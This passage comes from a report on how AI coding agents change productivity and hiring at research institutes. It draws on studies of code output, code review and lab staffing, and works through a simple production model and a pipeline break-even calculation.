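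The firm seems to have avoided immediate harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though they could not measure slower damage such as code that nobody understands. The risk is greater in science. Customers complain when an app crashes, but a mistake in the program that scores an evaluation can go unnoticed because the wrong number it produces is believable.

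Code review is already declining in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes by people who run fleets of agents. The rate for the same kind of contributor was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so some of them already had little of their work reviewed.

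Controlled experiments suggest smaller gains than the company reported. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower in early 2025. When it repeated the experiment with tools from later that year, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may be missing from the experiment.

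### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier who had not yet adopted AI coding tools. Simple autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%, agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 140%, and agents that work alone raised it by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, which are versions ready for others to use.

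They attribute the gap to the work people do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and managing releases, which AI has sped up much less. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at 1 or above, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

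A simplified version of their model, with one stage instead of several and equal weights for the two inputs, shows what 0.25 means for staffing:

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on turning it into something usable, and Y is finished output. All three start at 1. If agents raise X to 2.8, which is the 180% increase, Y rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code, Y would never pass 1.26. Doubling H while X is 2.8 raises Y to 2.27. Doubling human effort therefore adds 83% to output with agents, compared with 21% without them, so each person who can check and finish work adds far more output than before.

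The weights are invented, and the conclusion holds only while those later stages need people. The software firm handed much of its reviewing to AI within a year. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply to other kinds of work, and they could not observe software that companies keep for internal use.

Finishing more software does not always mean that people use more of it. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. An institute could easily make the same mistake with research tools, since agents can quickly build a website for every new interpretability method but do nothing to find people who want it.

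### Inside the AI companies

Frontier labs have the best agents and the most experience with them, and they still employ engineers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that people remained involved even though some components were becoming automated. AI had completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Only 11.9% of submissions counted as fully autonomous, and the rest needed a person to steer or contribute.

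"Fully autonomous" means fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so the 88% includes both changes that took three short messages and changes whose core an engineer rewrote by hand. The figure measures how often people take part, but an institute deciding how many to hire needs to know how much time they spend. Google DeepMind's own account has also changed since then. In a late November interview, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

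*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports internal OpenAI figures in which agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. Watching a training run is much like watching a pipeline, so an institute might soon need fewer people to monitor its pipelines. Services like the National Deep Inference Fabric depend on inference software, and the jobs of experienced engineers who work on it look safe for now.

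Agents can be expensive. Some of the heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day on them. Spending that much every working day would come to about $5.75 million a year, enough to pay 11 engineers the highest salary in METR's recent advert. The software firm, by contrast, was spending $856 a month per developer on its main coding agent.

### Work that agents cannot do from a screen

Biology institutes have less to gain from AI agents than teams that work entirely on computers, as the ten people who built Gemma Scope did. Fewer than half of the people behind the Allen Brain Observatory worked on software. If agents halved that work and changed nothing else, the team of about 57 would lose 12 or 13 posts. Somebody would still have to operate on the mice and notice when one was unwell. An agent can write control code for the instrumentation team's machines, but an engineer has to fit the parts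 and find out why a blade is tearing the tissue.

Some of biology's most laborious work is also done on computers. The male fly's wiring diagram involved 44 person-years of labour, and better software could remove a large part of this kind of work.

At the same time, agents could increase the demand for laboratory staff. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the top issue for science funders. In biology, validating an idea usually requires an experiment. If Janelia's planned AI tool suggested ten times as many hypotheses about its transparent fish, Janelia would need more people and tanks to test them, or would have to ignore most of them.

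### Who institutes are still hiring

Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how two colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's real work. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt with no help. The best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The testers concluded that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch."

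This seems to contradict TasteVal, where Claude Fable 5.1, one of the two models tied for first on Epoch's tasks, roughly matched the best experts at designing experiments. The results probably differ because every TasteVal run had a score to improve, while Epoch's tasks required judgement about what would be worth knowing.

In October, Epoch was still recruiting for research, design, product and media roles. The list did not include engineering, but product teams usually include engineers, so the omission is weak evidence that Epoch needs fewer of them. METR knows as much about agents as any outside organisation, and in 2026 it was still advertising for an experienced cloud engineer and for evaluation staff, whose job is now mostly to oversee the work.

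In the study by He and colleagues, junior and senior engineers at the software firm gained about equally from AI, so the study does not support hiring only senior people. An institute that stops hiring juniors will also run out of people who know its systems well enough to review what agents write.

The age of the code made more difference than the engineer's seniority. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a pipeline's staff engineers maintain long-lived code, while a postdoc usually writes a new program for each paper, so agents may help small labs more than pipelines.

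That would change how long a method has to last before a pipeline is worth building. The $2 million pipeline in the earlier interpretability example broke even at 250 items. If agents halved the lab's cost per item and left the pipeline's costs unchanged, it would break even at 667. But agents should also make a pipeline cheaper to set up, since that involves a lot of new code. If they halved the set-up cost too, the pipeline would break even at 333 items, so it would still need to run about a third longer than before to recover its costs.
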